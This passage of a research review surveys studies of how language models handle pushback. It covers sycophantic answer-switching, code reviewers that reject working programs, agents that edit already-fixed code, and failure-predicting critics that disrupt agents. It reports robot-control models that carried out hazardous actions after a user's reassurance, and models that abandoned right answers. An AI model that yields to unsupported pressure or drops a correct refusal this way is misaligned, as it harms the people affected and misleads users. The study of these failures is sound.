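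An agent can also give up a correct refusal. In *SayDo* (2026), the user pushed back when models controlling a robot declined a hazardous instruction. The models then carried out the hazardous action in 22 percent of these episodes when acting in a continuous loop of observation and control, compared with 10 percent in chat. In most cases where they gave in, they did so at the first push, which was only a reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original instruction in 2 of 220 closed-loop episodes but yielded to pushback in 54 more. The GPT models never yielded in 1,131 episodes with pushback.

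### Stubborn at rest, too sensitive to criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models can be overconfident in an answer yet drop it at once when someone criticizes it, and that these two tendencies partly offset each other.

In one experiment, researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and recorded the probability each model gave to its choice. They then presented advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, such as 70 percent. In half of the conditions the tested model could see its first answer, and in the rest "xx" replaced it.

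The detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B. When the advice contained no answer and the model could see its own first choice, it never changed its answer. When the advice opposed that choice, the model changed its answer 39 percent of the time with the choice visible and 85 percent of the time with it hidden. Seeing its earlier answer therefore made the model more likely to keep it. On an easy task, the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the experimenters had substituted for its own, so it wasn't merely copying the answer it saw.

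How much should opposing advice count? If the model gives its choice probability $p$ and the adviser is right with probability $q$, the odds that the model's choice is right after the advice are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

These odds fall below 1:1 when $p$ is less than $q$, so an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's reliability exceeds the reasoner's confidence in its own answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched much more readily than an ideal reasoner would.

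| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

The first row is the most informative because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question does no better than chance, so its advice should change nothing. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by almost the right amount.

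When Gemma could see its first answer, it still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it should have, but its tendency to keep the visible answer more than offset this and left it slightly overconfident. A prompt that leaves out the earlier answer to encourage a fresh look may therefore make the model more vulnerable to a bad critic. Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Of these, only o1-preview reasons before it replies. The Gemma models and GPT-4o had to answer immediately in a fixed format, so they couldn't work through the question again as they could in an ordinary review.

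### Why training may teach deference

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which people compare pairs of replies and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. If raters sometimes favour a reply that agrees with them over one that corrects them, training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several AI assistants in 2023, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) says they traced it partly to this kind of training. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) cites that case as a reason to measure sycophancy in longer conversations. The paper found that larger models and models trained for reasoning gave way to users less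 than others in the same family.

Human preference ratings are the usual explanation for sycophancy, but they may not fully account for it. If people in the training text mostly object when something is wrong, a model could learn to defer before anyone rates its replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the usual explanation in its title and measures sycophancy at different stages of training, which is the right way to find out when models learn to defer.

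Work on the activity inside models, summarized in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, suggests that a model still represents the right answer when it switches to a wrong one under pushback. This work traces sycophancy to late layers of the network that override a correct answer already present in earlier layers.

If a model represents the truth, it should be possible to suppress deference alone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It compared how models agreed with users' true and false claims about simple facts the models knew. The two kinds of agreement looked nearly identical in early layers but had separated by the middle layers. Pushing the internal activity in one direction increased false agreement and left true agreement almost unchanged.

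Ma and colleagues found the opposite pattern for changed answers. The components that caused models to abandon right answers under pressure overlapped substantially with those that caused them to correct wrong answers when given evidence. Both results can be true, because a model may distinguish true claims from false ones and still use many of the same components whenever it changes an answer, whether or not the change is justified.

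### A model that never yields can't learn

A model that never changes an answer shows no sycophancy, but it also ignores users who point out real mistakes. Ma and colleagues therefore measured both "unsupported yielding", which is giving up a right answer when the user pushes back without new information, and "rational updating", which is correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. They averaged the rates over four sets of questions.

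| Model | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the same note, as the user's own claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B yielded to pressure about a quarter as often as the Llama models and updated almost as often, which shows that a model can resist pressure without losing much of its ability to learn. The last column shows that all four models were less willing to accept good evidence from a user than the same evidence in a neutral note, even though three of them gave way to a user's unsupported assertion about half the time or more.

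Ma and colleagues then trained the models to hold right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking task, this reduced Llama-3.1's yielding by 33 points, but it also reduced its updating by 49 to 54 points. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training improved both. Training on both goals together worked better, but there was still a trade-off for every model on some datasets. For Qwen3-8B, which yielded least to begin with, the training against pressure increased yielding on all four datasets.

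Their tests have two weaknesses. The pressure message named a wrong answer as well as expressing doubt, so the yielding rates don't measure the effect of doubt alone. The evidence was always sound and was given only to models that were wrong, so a model that believed any document would score perfectly on updating. Avena and colleagues' results suggest that such trust could be harmful. A complete test would also give misleading evidence to models that are right.

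### Room to reason before replying

Lee (2026) argues in *Room to Reconsider* that some of the apparent conflict comes from cutting models off too early. Lee asked four open models multiple-choice questions and answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write up to a set number of tokens before choosing a final answer.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Accuracy before | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Net change (points) |
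|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
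| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

MMLU covers many academic subjects, and ARC is a set of school science questions. The longer limit turned a small loss into a gain in all three Qwen comparisons by adding repairs. The harm rate barely changed in two of them and rose in the third, so more room to reason did not protect right answers. OLMo's estimated loss on ARC may be due to chance, but its baseline was also slightly above its break-even point of 74.2 percent.

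Many of the repairs have a simpler explanation. Lee read the first answer immediately after the question, before the model could reason, so the challenge gave the model its first chance to work through the problem. It might have done just as well with that chance at the start. The experiment can't show that pushback itself is useful without a run that lets the model reason first, or one that gives it the same space to reason without expressing any doubt. It does show that a model can look unable to correct itself simply because a test limits it to very short replies.

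An internal signal that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped predict whether it would abandon a right one, but only when replies were short. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity, without letting it reason, to stop it from abandoning right answers. This cut the harm rate from 6.1 percent to zero, but the recovery rate fell from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Telling the same model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference when replies were short.

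These models are small, and they faced only unsupported doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recalculations suggest that working through a problem again can help larger models too. A wrong argument is harder to handle by reworking the problem, because the model may use the extra room to reason to follow the argument to the wrong answer.

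## Experiments with reviewers of code that already works

In software, objections usually come from a reviewer, a person or model that reads a finished program and decides whether it needs changes. Code is well suited to studying the harm a review can do, because researchers can run the same tests before and after the review to see whether it broke a program that used to pass.

Because a working program can survive a change, harm to code takes three steps. The reviewer rejects a working program (a false rejection), someone changes the program in response (a needless edit), and the change breaks it (a regression). Write $f$ for the share of working programs that the reviewer rejects, $e$ for the share of those that someone then edits, and $b$ for the share of those edits that break the program. The harm rate from false rejections is

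$$h = f \times e \times b$$

If a reviewer rejects half of all working programs and every rejection leads to an edit, the harm rate is 1 percent when one edit in fifty breaks the program and 12.5 percent when one in four does.

A reviewer may reject a program for a real fault that the tests don't cover, and these experiments would count that as a false rejection.

### Verdicts on programs the reviewer can't run

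In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen measured the first of these rates. For each of more than 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of algorithms with known bugs), they paired a correct program with a faulty one. Five models read the task description and one program, without running it, and answered whether the code met the requirement. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required a short explanation, and the longest required an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

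The results on HumanEval were as follows.

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
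| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

The longest prompt made every model stricter than the shortest one did. The models missed fewer bugs but rejected many more correct programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o caught 19 more faulty programs and rejected 267 more correct ones.

Even that comparison makes the long prompt look too good, because half the programs in the test were faulty. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct and GPT-4o reviews them with the same error rates it had on HumanEval. If asked only for a verdict, it would reject 236 correct drafts and 98 faulty ones. If also asked for an explanation and a fix, it would reject 659 correct drafts and all 100 faulty ones, so 87 percent of its rejections would be mistaken.

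The prompts asked for the verdict first, and GPT-4o doesn't reason before it replies, so writing the explanations can't have caused these rejections. The request itself must have changed the verdict. This resembles the effect of requests that presuppose an error, since asking for a fix suggests that something needs fixing. The models were also answering without first tracing through the program, and they might have done better if they had.

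The effect is less certain for Claude and Gemini. Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again to test a filter for false rejections. In the second run, Claude rejected 46.0 percent of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 36.0 percent, and Gemini rejected 25.0 percent, down from 34.1 percent. So two runs of the same prompt can differ by nine or ten points, which is about as much as either model's rate rose between the shortest prompt and the longest. GPT-4o's rate rose by 47 points, far more than this variation could explain, and its second run gave a similar result (70.7 percent).

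### The reasons reviewers give

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main complaint. In 48.2 percent, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In 14.1 percent, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task description. In 13.2 percent, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early, and in 11.7 percent it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

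So the reviewers mostly claimed that working programs gave wrong results, rather than objecting to minor details. Jin and Chen suggest making a reviewer cite the requirement that the program violates and give an input that shows the failure. This seems sensible, because a correct program has no such input, and anyone can check a false claim by running the code.

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for 14 models that checked programs for faults such as memory errors and endless loops. Of 148 reports of bugs that didn't exist, another language model attributed 49 percent to faulty reasoning, 19 percent to misunderstanding the property being checked, and 5 percent to inventing a bug outright. But the 14 models also missed real faults in 1,069 cases. These counts don't give error rates, which depend on how many programs were sound,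 but they are a reason not to assume that models lean towards rejection on every task.

The written explanation can also contradict the verdict. Of 61 contradictory reviews by GPT-4o, 93 percent rejected the program while describing it as correct in the explanation. An automatic loop that reads only the verdict would send such a program for repair. Gemini's contradictory reviews mostly approved the program while pointing out a defect.

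The explanation for a correct rejection can also mislead the repair. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, it identified the type of bug only 59 percent of the time, but it nearly always described the symptom correctly, for example that the program would return a wrong result.

### Newer reviewers, harder bugs

The five models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, has had several successors. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran a similar test with ten much newer models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. In their main experiment, agents carried out chains of 20 requests on real open-source Python projects, and hidden tests checked the work on each request. For the review test, Cuadron and Gupta paired each of 1,090 implementations that had failed those tests with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the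 ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations.

None of the models reviewed code reliably. The three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6) rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct implementations. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 rejected code far less often, but they accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. No model's rejection rate for wrong code exceeded its rejection rate for correct code by more than 15 percentage points. On average, the models' verdicts were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

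GPT-4o accepted hardly any faulty HumanEval programs, but those were short functions with planted bugs, so the newer result doesn't mean that reviewers have become worse. The wrong implementations in the newer test came from agents that had worked on a whole project and reported the request as complete, so a capable model had already overlooked their faults. A model also wrote the specifications from the hidden tests. Although other models checked them carefully, some "wrong" code may violate an expectation that the text doesn't make clear.

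The newer test does show that a stricter reviewer isn't necessarily better at telling correct code from wrong code. The OpenAI models caught more of the wrong code mainly by rejecting more code, whether it was correct or not.

### When an agent is told that working code is broken

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would make needless edits when given out-of-date bug reports. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and applied the developers' fix before the agent started, so each report described a fault that no longer existed. Agents could add tests or documentation, but the right response was to leave the working code alone. Agents based on five models changed the code in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

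Gloaguen and colleagues varied the instruction for two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent made a needless edit.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

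In about a quarter of the runs where Sonnet needlessly changed the code after seeing only the report, it had acknowledged that the bug was fixed. Under the last two instructions, it recognized the fix about equally often (in 79.5 and 81.0 percent of runs), but it made far fewer edits when the instruction treated leaving the code alone as acceptable. These figures rely on a language model's labels, which agreed fairly well with human labels. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason more made no significant difference.

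The last instruction reduced necessary edits as well as needless ones. On 150 tasks, the code contained an earlier patch that didn't work. With only the bug report, Sonnet left the faulty code unchanged 71 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 77 percent. The last instruction raised these rates to 81 and 94 percent.

Agents don't seem to edit more than necessary in general. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined patches for bugs that needed fixing and found that, on average, 11 percent of the pieces of code in an agent's patch were unneeded. Developers' own patches for the same bugs contained slightly more unneeded code. Agents therefore probably make needless edits to code that was already fixed because they are told something is broken, as they are when a reviewer wrongly rejects working code.

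### How often a needless edit breaks the program

Gloaguen and colleagues counted any change to working code as a failure, even a harmless one. Cuadron and Gupta instead measured whether the code still worked after an unnecessary repair. They told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that randomly chosen correct submissions of theirs had failed verification, and gave the agent one round to repair each. The work still passed its tests after about 98 percent of these rounds.

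Falsely rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 points, which is reassuring, at least for agents that can run their code. But ten false alarms, each with a 2 percent chance of breaking something, would damage about 18 percent of projects if the chances were independent. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected every other correct submission, the agents lost most of the improvement that honest failure messages had brought, though they still completed at least as many projects as with no messages.

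Accurate failure messages also led models to break some working code. In the main test, giving a model one message and one repair round after each failed request raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. It also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke.

### Two models reviewing each other's drafts

The agents that withstood false alarms well could test their changes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied review without that safeguard. They gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and had each model review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, then either returned the draft unchanged or wrote a revised program. The researchers instructed it not to run or test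 anything. They used hidden tests to grade the programs with and without review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixes | Regressions | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | 30% | 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | 30% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | 79% | 6.0% |
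| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | 64% | 7.2% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 of the 106 that worked and fixed 3 of the 10 that failed. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it broke 5 of the 83 that worked and fixed 26 of the 33 that failed. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by almost 13 points, so its results on Claude's programs don't show that it is a bad reviewer in general.

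Much of the difference comes from Claude's higher baseline. If GPT-5.5 had reviewed Claude's drafts with the same recovery and harm rates as on its own drafts, it would have fixed about six programs and broken about eight, turning a gain of 15 into a loss of one or two. The rest of the ten-program loss came from GPT-5.5 fixing a smaller share of Claude's errors and breaking a larger share of Claude's working programs. The lower recovery rate is unsurprising if Claude's few errors were hard ones, but with only ten failures the rate is very uncertain.

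The reviewer's ability also mattered. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the draft, 83 to 84 percent of the final programs passed, whichever model wrote the draft. When Claude reviewed it, 90 to 91 percent passed. Claude alone scored 91.4 percent, so having it review GPT-5.5's drafts worked no better than having it solve the problems itself, and cost nearly twice as much per task ($0.44 compared with $0.23). On these results, there was no reason to use a reviewer if Claude was available to write the program.

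Some of GPT-5.5's errors may have been in formatting rather than programming. In one of the 26 fixes, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading the code. Xiang and colleagues read only a selection of cases by hand, so the number of fixes like this is unknown. If there were many, GPT-5.5's baseline understates its programming ability, and its drafts needed a reviewer less than the table suggests.

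The sample is also small. The gains from reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts are fairly secure, but the loss from GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts is based on 16 programs that changed status. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value for that loss was 0.046, and one fewer regression would probably have raised it above the usual threshold of 0.05. A direct comparison of the two mixed pairings found no significant difference between their final pass rates, so the experiment doesn't establish which order gives the better final program.

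### Why a reviewer rewrites a program that works

The cases that Xiang and colleagues read by hand suggest how revision breaks working code. For one problem, Claude wrote a passing draft that found the median of a moving window by keeping its numbers in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a different data structure, a pair of heaps or something like it, and the new program failed. In another case, GPT-5.5 deleted a small check from its own working draft, and the program no longer handled an edge case. Claude also broke one of its own drafts by changing how the code handled a boundary.

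The successful reviews they describe more often kept the draft's structure and repaired one fault. They conclude that helpful reviewers make local edits and harmful ones rewrite, but this is a hypothesis because they didn't measure how often either model rewrote a draft.

The prompt gave reviewers reason to rewrite working code. It asked them to identify inefficiencies as well as bugs, although leaving a slower program unchanged does no harm if it passes its tests. It also required a complete final program every time, without a separate decision about whether to change the code. Xiang and colleagues suggest having reviewers make that decision first. The results from stale bug reports support this idea, but they also suggest that reviewers would then leave more faulty programs unchanged.

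The ban on running code probably increased the harm. A reviewer that tested its heap-based version on a few examples might have noticed the failure and kept the original. It might also have found more real bugs, so lifting the ban could have improved both rates. The experiment covers self-contained problems and a single review, so it is weak evidence about long agent runs. Cim and colleagues found that agents in such runs sometimes broke their own correct patches and then repaired them.

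A different model may notice errors that the writer would miss again, but this benefit is hard to separate from that of using a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A review by Opus in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, was no better a reviewer than Opus. Song measured how many errors reviewers found and didn't have them revise anything, so the experiment can't show whether revisions based on reviews by two different models break fewer programs.

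### Adding another model's material to the prompt

A second model can cause regressions without reviewing the program. In the revision test mentioned earlier, Reitich had Llama 3.2 write one program for each of 960 MBPP tasks and kept the 357 that passed their tests. Llama then revised each passing program twice, starting from the original both times. One revision used only the task and the program, while the other also used a "helper artifact" that Mistral had generated. The instruction, settings and tests were the same for both revisions.

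Without the extra material, Llama broke 28 of the 357 programs. With it, Llama broke 100.

| Result after the two revisions | Programs |
|---|---|
| Still worked both times | 246 |
| Broke only with Mistral's material | 83 |
| Broke only without it | 11 |
| Broke both times | 17 |

The revision without Mistral's material is a control. Llama solved only 37 percent of the tasks at first, so some of its passing programs may have passed by luck, and any rewrite could break those. Both revisions carried that risk, so the difference between them of 72 programs, or about 20 percentage points, comes from the added material. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 15 to 25 points.

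An experiment that starts only from passing programs can measure harm but not benefit, because revision has nothing to repair. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment with false alarms has the same limitation. In Reitich's experiment, the other 603 of the 960 programs failed their tests, and Mistral's material might have helped Llama fix many of them. If Llama had revised all 960 with the material, it would have needed to repair 100 of those failures, or about 17 percent, to make up for the working programs it broke. Without the material, it would have needed to repair 28, or about 5 percent.

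## Experiments that interrupt agents in the middle of a task

Some systems use a critic to check an agent's work during the task, whereas the code reviewers in the last section mostly received finished programs. After each action, the critic reads the task and the steps so far and estimates how likely the run is to fail. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system either undoes the action and lets the agent try again (rollback) or keeps the action and adds a warning to what the agent reads next.

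### A critic that predicts failure well

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as the critic on 7,636 steps from agents' earlier runs. They labelled every step in a run by how the run ended, so the critic learned to predict failure but not to identify the step that caused it.

On 21 tasks held out of training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. This means that, given one random step from the failed runs and one from the successful runs, the critic had a 94% chance of assigning a higher probability of failure to the step from the failed run. Random guessing would score 0.5.

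The critic then monitored three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. Each agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could interrupt it up to three times, whenever its estimated chance of failure exceeded 60 percent. Vasudev and colleagues tested rollback and warnings, each with and without calibration. Calibration rescales the critic's probabilities so that, for example, about 70 percent of the steps it scores at 70 percent come from failing runs.

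The agents worked on 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 tasks from GAIA (which tests general assistants on research and tool use) and 202 simulated household chores from ALFWorld. The critic's training data included no ALFWorld runs.

| Benchmark and agent | Success without critic | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions | Best change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% | −2.3 |
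| HotpotQA, GLM | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% | −25.5 |
| GAIA, Qwen | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% | −4.4 |
| GAIA, GLM | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% | −3.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% | +0.5 |

(The paper prints −4.4 for GLM on GAIA, but its own success rates give −3.3.)

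On HotpotQA and GAIA, none of the 24 combinations of agent and version beat the agent working alone. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance. The smaller losses on GAIA could be due to chance, because with 30 tasks the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points.

The gains on ALFWorld are also uncertain. The largest, 2.8 points for Qwen, has a p-value of 0.014, but it is the best of four versions. If that p-value doesn't allow for the four attempts, a standard correction raises it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as a sign of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size. They also write that no version did harm on ALFWorld, although three of the twelve combinations finished slightly below the baseline.

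Overall, the results fit the break-even arithmetic, since the only gains came where agents nearly always failed. But a high failure rate didn't guarantee a gain. Qwen failed 81 percent of the GAIA tasks without a critic, and every version of the critic seemed to make it worse.

### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks, with and without the critic, before anyone switches it on. The trial gives the baseline failure rate $p$, the recovery rate $r$ and the harm rate $d$ (which they call disruption). Written in terms of failures, the break-even condition is that the critic helps if

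$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In their pilot, Qwen failed about 89 percent of ALFWorld tasks. The critic rescued 12 percent of the failures and disrupted 56 percent of the successes. The threshold and the expected change are therefore

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56} \approx 82\%, \qquad 0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$$

Since 89 is more than 82, the test favours using the critic, with a gain of about 4.5 points. (With the unrounded failure rate it is 4.7, exactly what rollback gained in the pilot.)

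These rates come from very few successes. They are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks in which Qwen succeeded 16 times out of 150 on its own. The critic would then have turned 9 of those successes into failures and 16 of the 134 failures into successes. With 9 out of 16, the true harm rate could easily be anywhere from 33 to 77 percent. The direction of the net effect is also in doubt, because if the critic's changes were equally likely to help or harm, at least 16 of the 25 changed outcomes would be improvements about 11 percent of the time.

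The test also does less than it seems to. The failure rate exceeds the threshold exactly when the critic raised the success rate in the pilot, so the formula adds nothing to a comparison of the two totals. The separate rates are useful only for predicting what will happen at a different baseline, and here the prediction was poor. In the full run of 202 tasks, Qwen's success rate without the critic was 5.8 percent, about half the pilot's 10.7. The pilot's rates would then predict a gain of about 8 points. Rollback gained 2.1 at most. (The paper's text gives 4.7 points for rollback in the full run, but that doesn't match its results table.)

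A pilot of this size is much better at detecting a large drop in performance. MiniMax's drop on HotpotQA would show up in 50 tasks as a fall from about 32 successes to 19. Vasudev and colleagues say the test is mainly useful for showing when not to intervene, and they warn that rates measured on one kind of task probably won't carry over to another.

### Why accurate predictions can still do harm

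AUROC depends only on how the critic ranks steps, but the critic interrupts a run when its predicted chance of failure exceeds a set threshold. Suppose a critic gives every step of a failing run a 99 percent chance of failure and every step of a successful run a 90 percent chance. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 60 percent it interrupts every run.

Something like this happened to Qwen on HotpotQA. In one set of 100 questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without the critic. When the critic was on, it intervened at least three times on 78 of the questions, which must include at least 36 that Qwen could answer alone.

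False alarms can also lead to more alarms. When asked which "Roseanne" star is in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, and the agent started a search. The critic then flagged the search, and the cycle continued until the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA questions that ended with no answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent, which accounts for much of its large drop in performance.

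Even when an alarm is correct, the agent has to work out what is wrong. The standard warning told the agent that its action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. It didn't identify a fault, and the critic hadn't been trained to find one. Sometimes the prompt to try again was enough. Qwen first guessed that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals, but after three interruptions it looked the question up and corrected itself. On another question, interruptions led it to drop the correct date, 1974, and answer 2004 after a long search.

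Agents respond very differently to being interrupted. Without calibration, the critic interrupted GLM 2.5 times per HotpotQA question and MiniMax 2.8 times. Under rollback, GLM's success rate stayed at 70.3 percent, while MiniMax's fell by 26 points. Vasudev and colleagues attribute part of GLM's resilience to calibration, which reduced the number of times it was interrupted by 71 percent, but GLM did no better with calibration than without it.

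The paper's explanation based on recovery and disruption rates is harder to verify. It reports that the critic disrupted 7.3 MiniMax runs for each one it rescued, yet its table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries. A nearly even split can't produce losses of 26 and 30 points. The success rates with and without the critic are more reliable evidence than these counts.

### Changing the critic, the threshold and the message

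Vasudev and colleagues also trained four versions of a larger critic with 14 billion parameters, 23 times as many as the original. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.752 to 0.927, and none beat the original. The researchers think the variety of the training data limited performance. They didn't let the larger critics interrupt any agents, so this part of the study shows only that the larger critics didn't predict failure better.

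They also compared the critic with cruder rules for when to roll back an action, using Qwen on HotpotQA.

| Rule for interrupting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| As often as the critic, without its predictions | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic, threshold of 60% | 51.0% |
| Critic, threshold of 70% | 54.0% |

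Interrupting the agent as often as the critic did, but without using the critic's predictions, did almost as badly as using them. This suggests that the interruptions themselves caused most of the damage. The agent scored below its baseline at every threshold tested from 40 to 90 percent. Small differences in the table mean little, since the same setting scored 51 percent here and 54.7 percent in the main experiment.

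Vasudev and colleagues traced all the HotpotQA losses to interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. They advise against intervening that early, which seems sensible for questions an agent can answer from memory but doesn't solve the problem in general. Waiting until after step 5 still left Qwen 4 points below its baseline on HotpotQA, and it turned rollback's small gain on ALFWorld into a loss of 1.5 points.

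Changing the message helped some agents and hurt others. Removing the warning text raised Qwen's success from 49.7 to 52.0 percent and lowered GLM's from 71.0 to 68.7. In another test, the agent's own model explained the problem using a template that began with "STOP" and told the agent to try a different approach. Qwen rose to 54.0 percent, still below its baseline of 57.0, and MiniMax fell from 36.7 to 24.7. The template was worded as if there had been an error, like the harmful revision requests in earlier sections.

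Vasudev and colleagues estimated what rollback could achieve on HotpotQA if the critic never raised a false alarm, by counting interventions only on runs that had failed without them. Success rose by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. A perfect predictor would have rescued only about 11 to 18 percent of the failures. Running each task twice and keeping the better result, with perfect knowledge of which was better, would have gained 6.7 to 11 points.

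Ordinary variation between runs could also explain most of the critic's flips between success and failure. In the set of 100 questions described above, the critic "disrupted" 11 successes and "rescued" 7 failures. Two runs of Qwen without the critic differ enough that keeping the better result for each question would add 11 points.

### Agents that operate screens

Results for feedback during a task are more favourable in studies of agents that use a computer or phone through its screen. These agents often include a reflector, a critic that compares screenshots taken before and after an action to judge whether it worked.

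Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to make those judgments more accurate in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*. (This is a different Ma from the one who studied sycophancy.) Their system first compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws boxes around the changes. A model then describes each change without being told what the action was meant to do, and discards irrelevant ones, such as a change in the clock display. The model is told the action's aim only after this step, and then judges whether the action succeeded.

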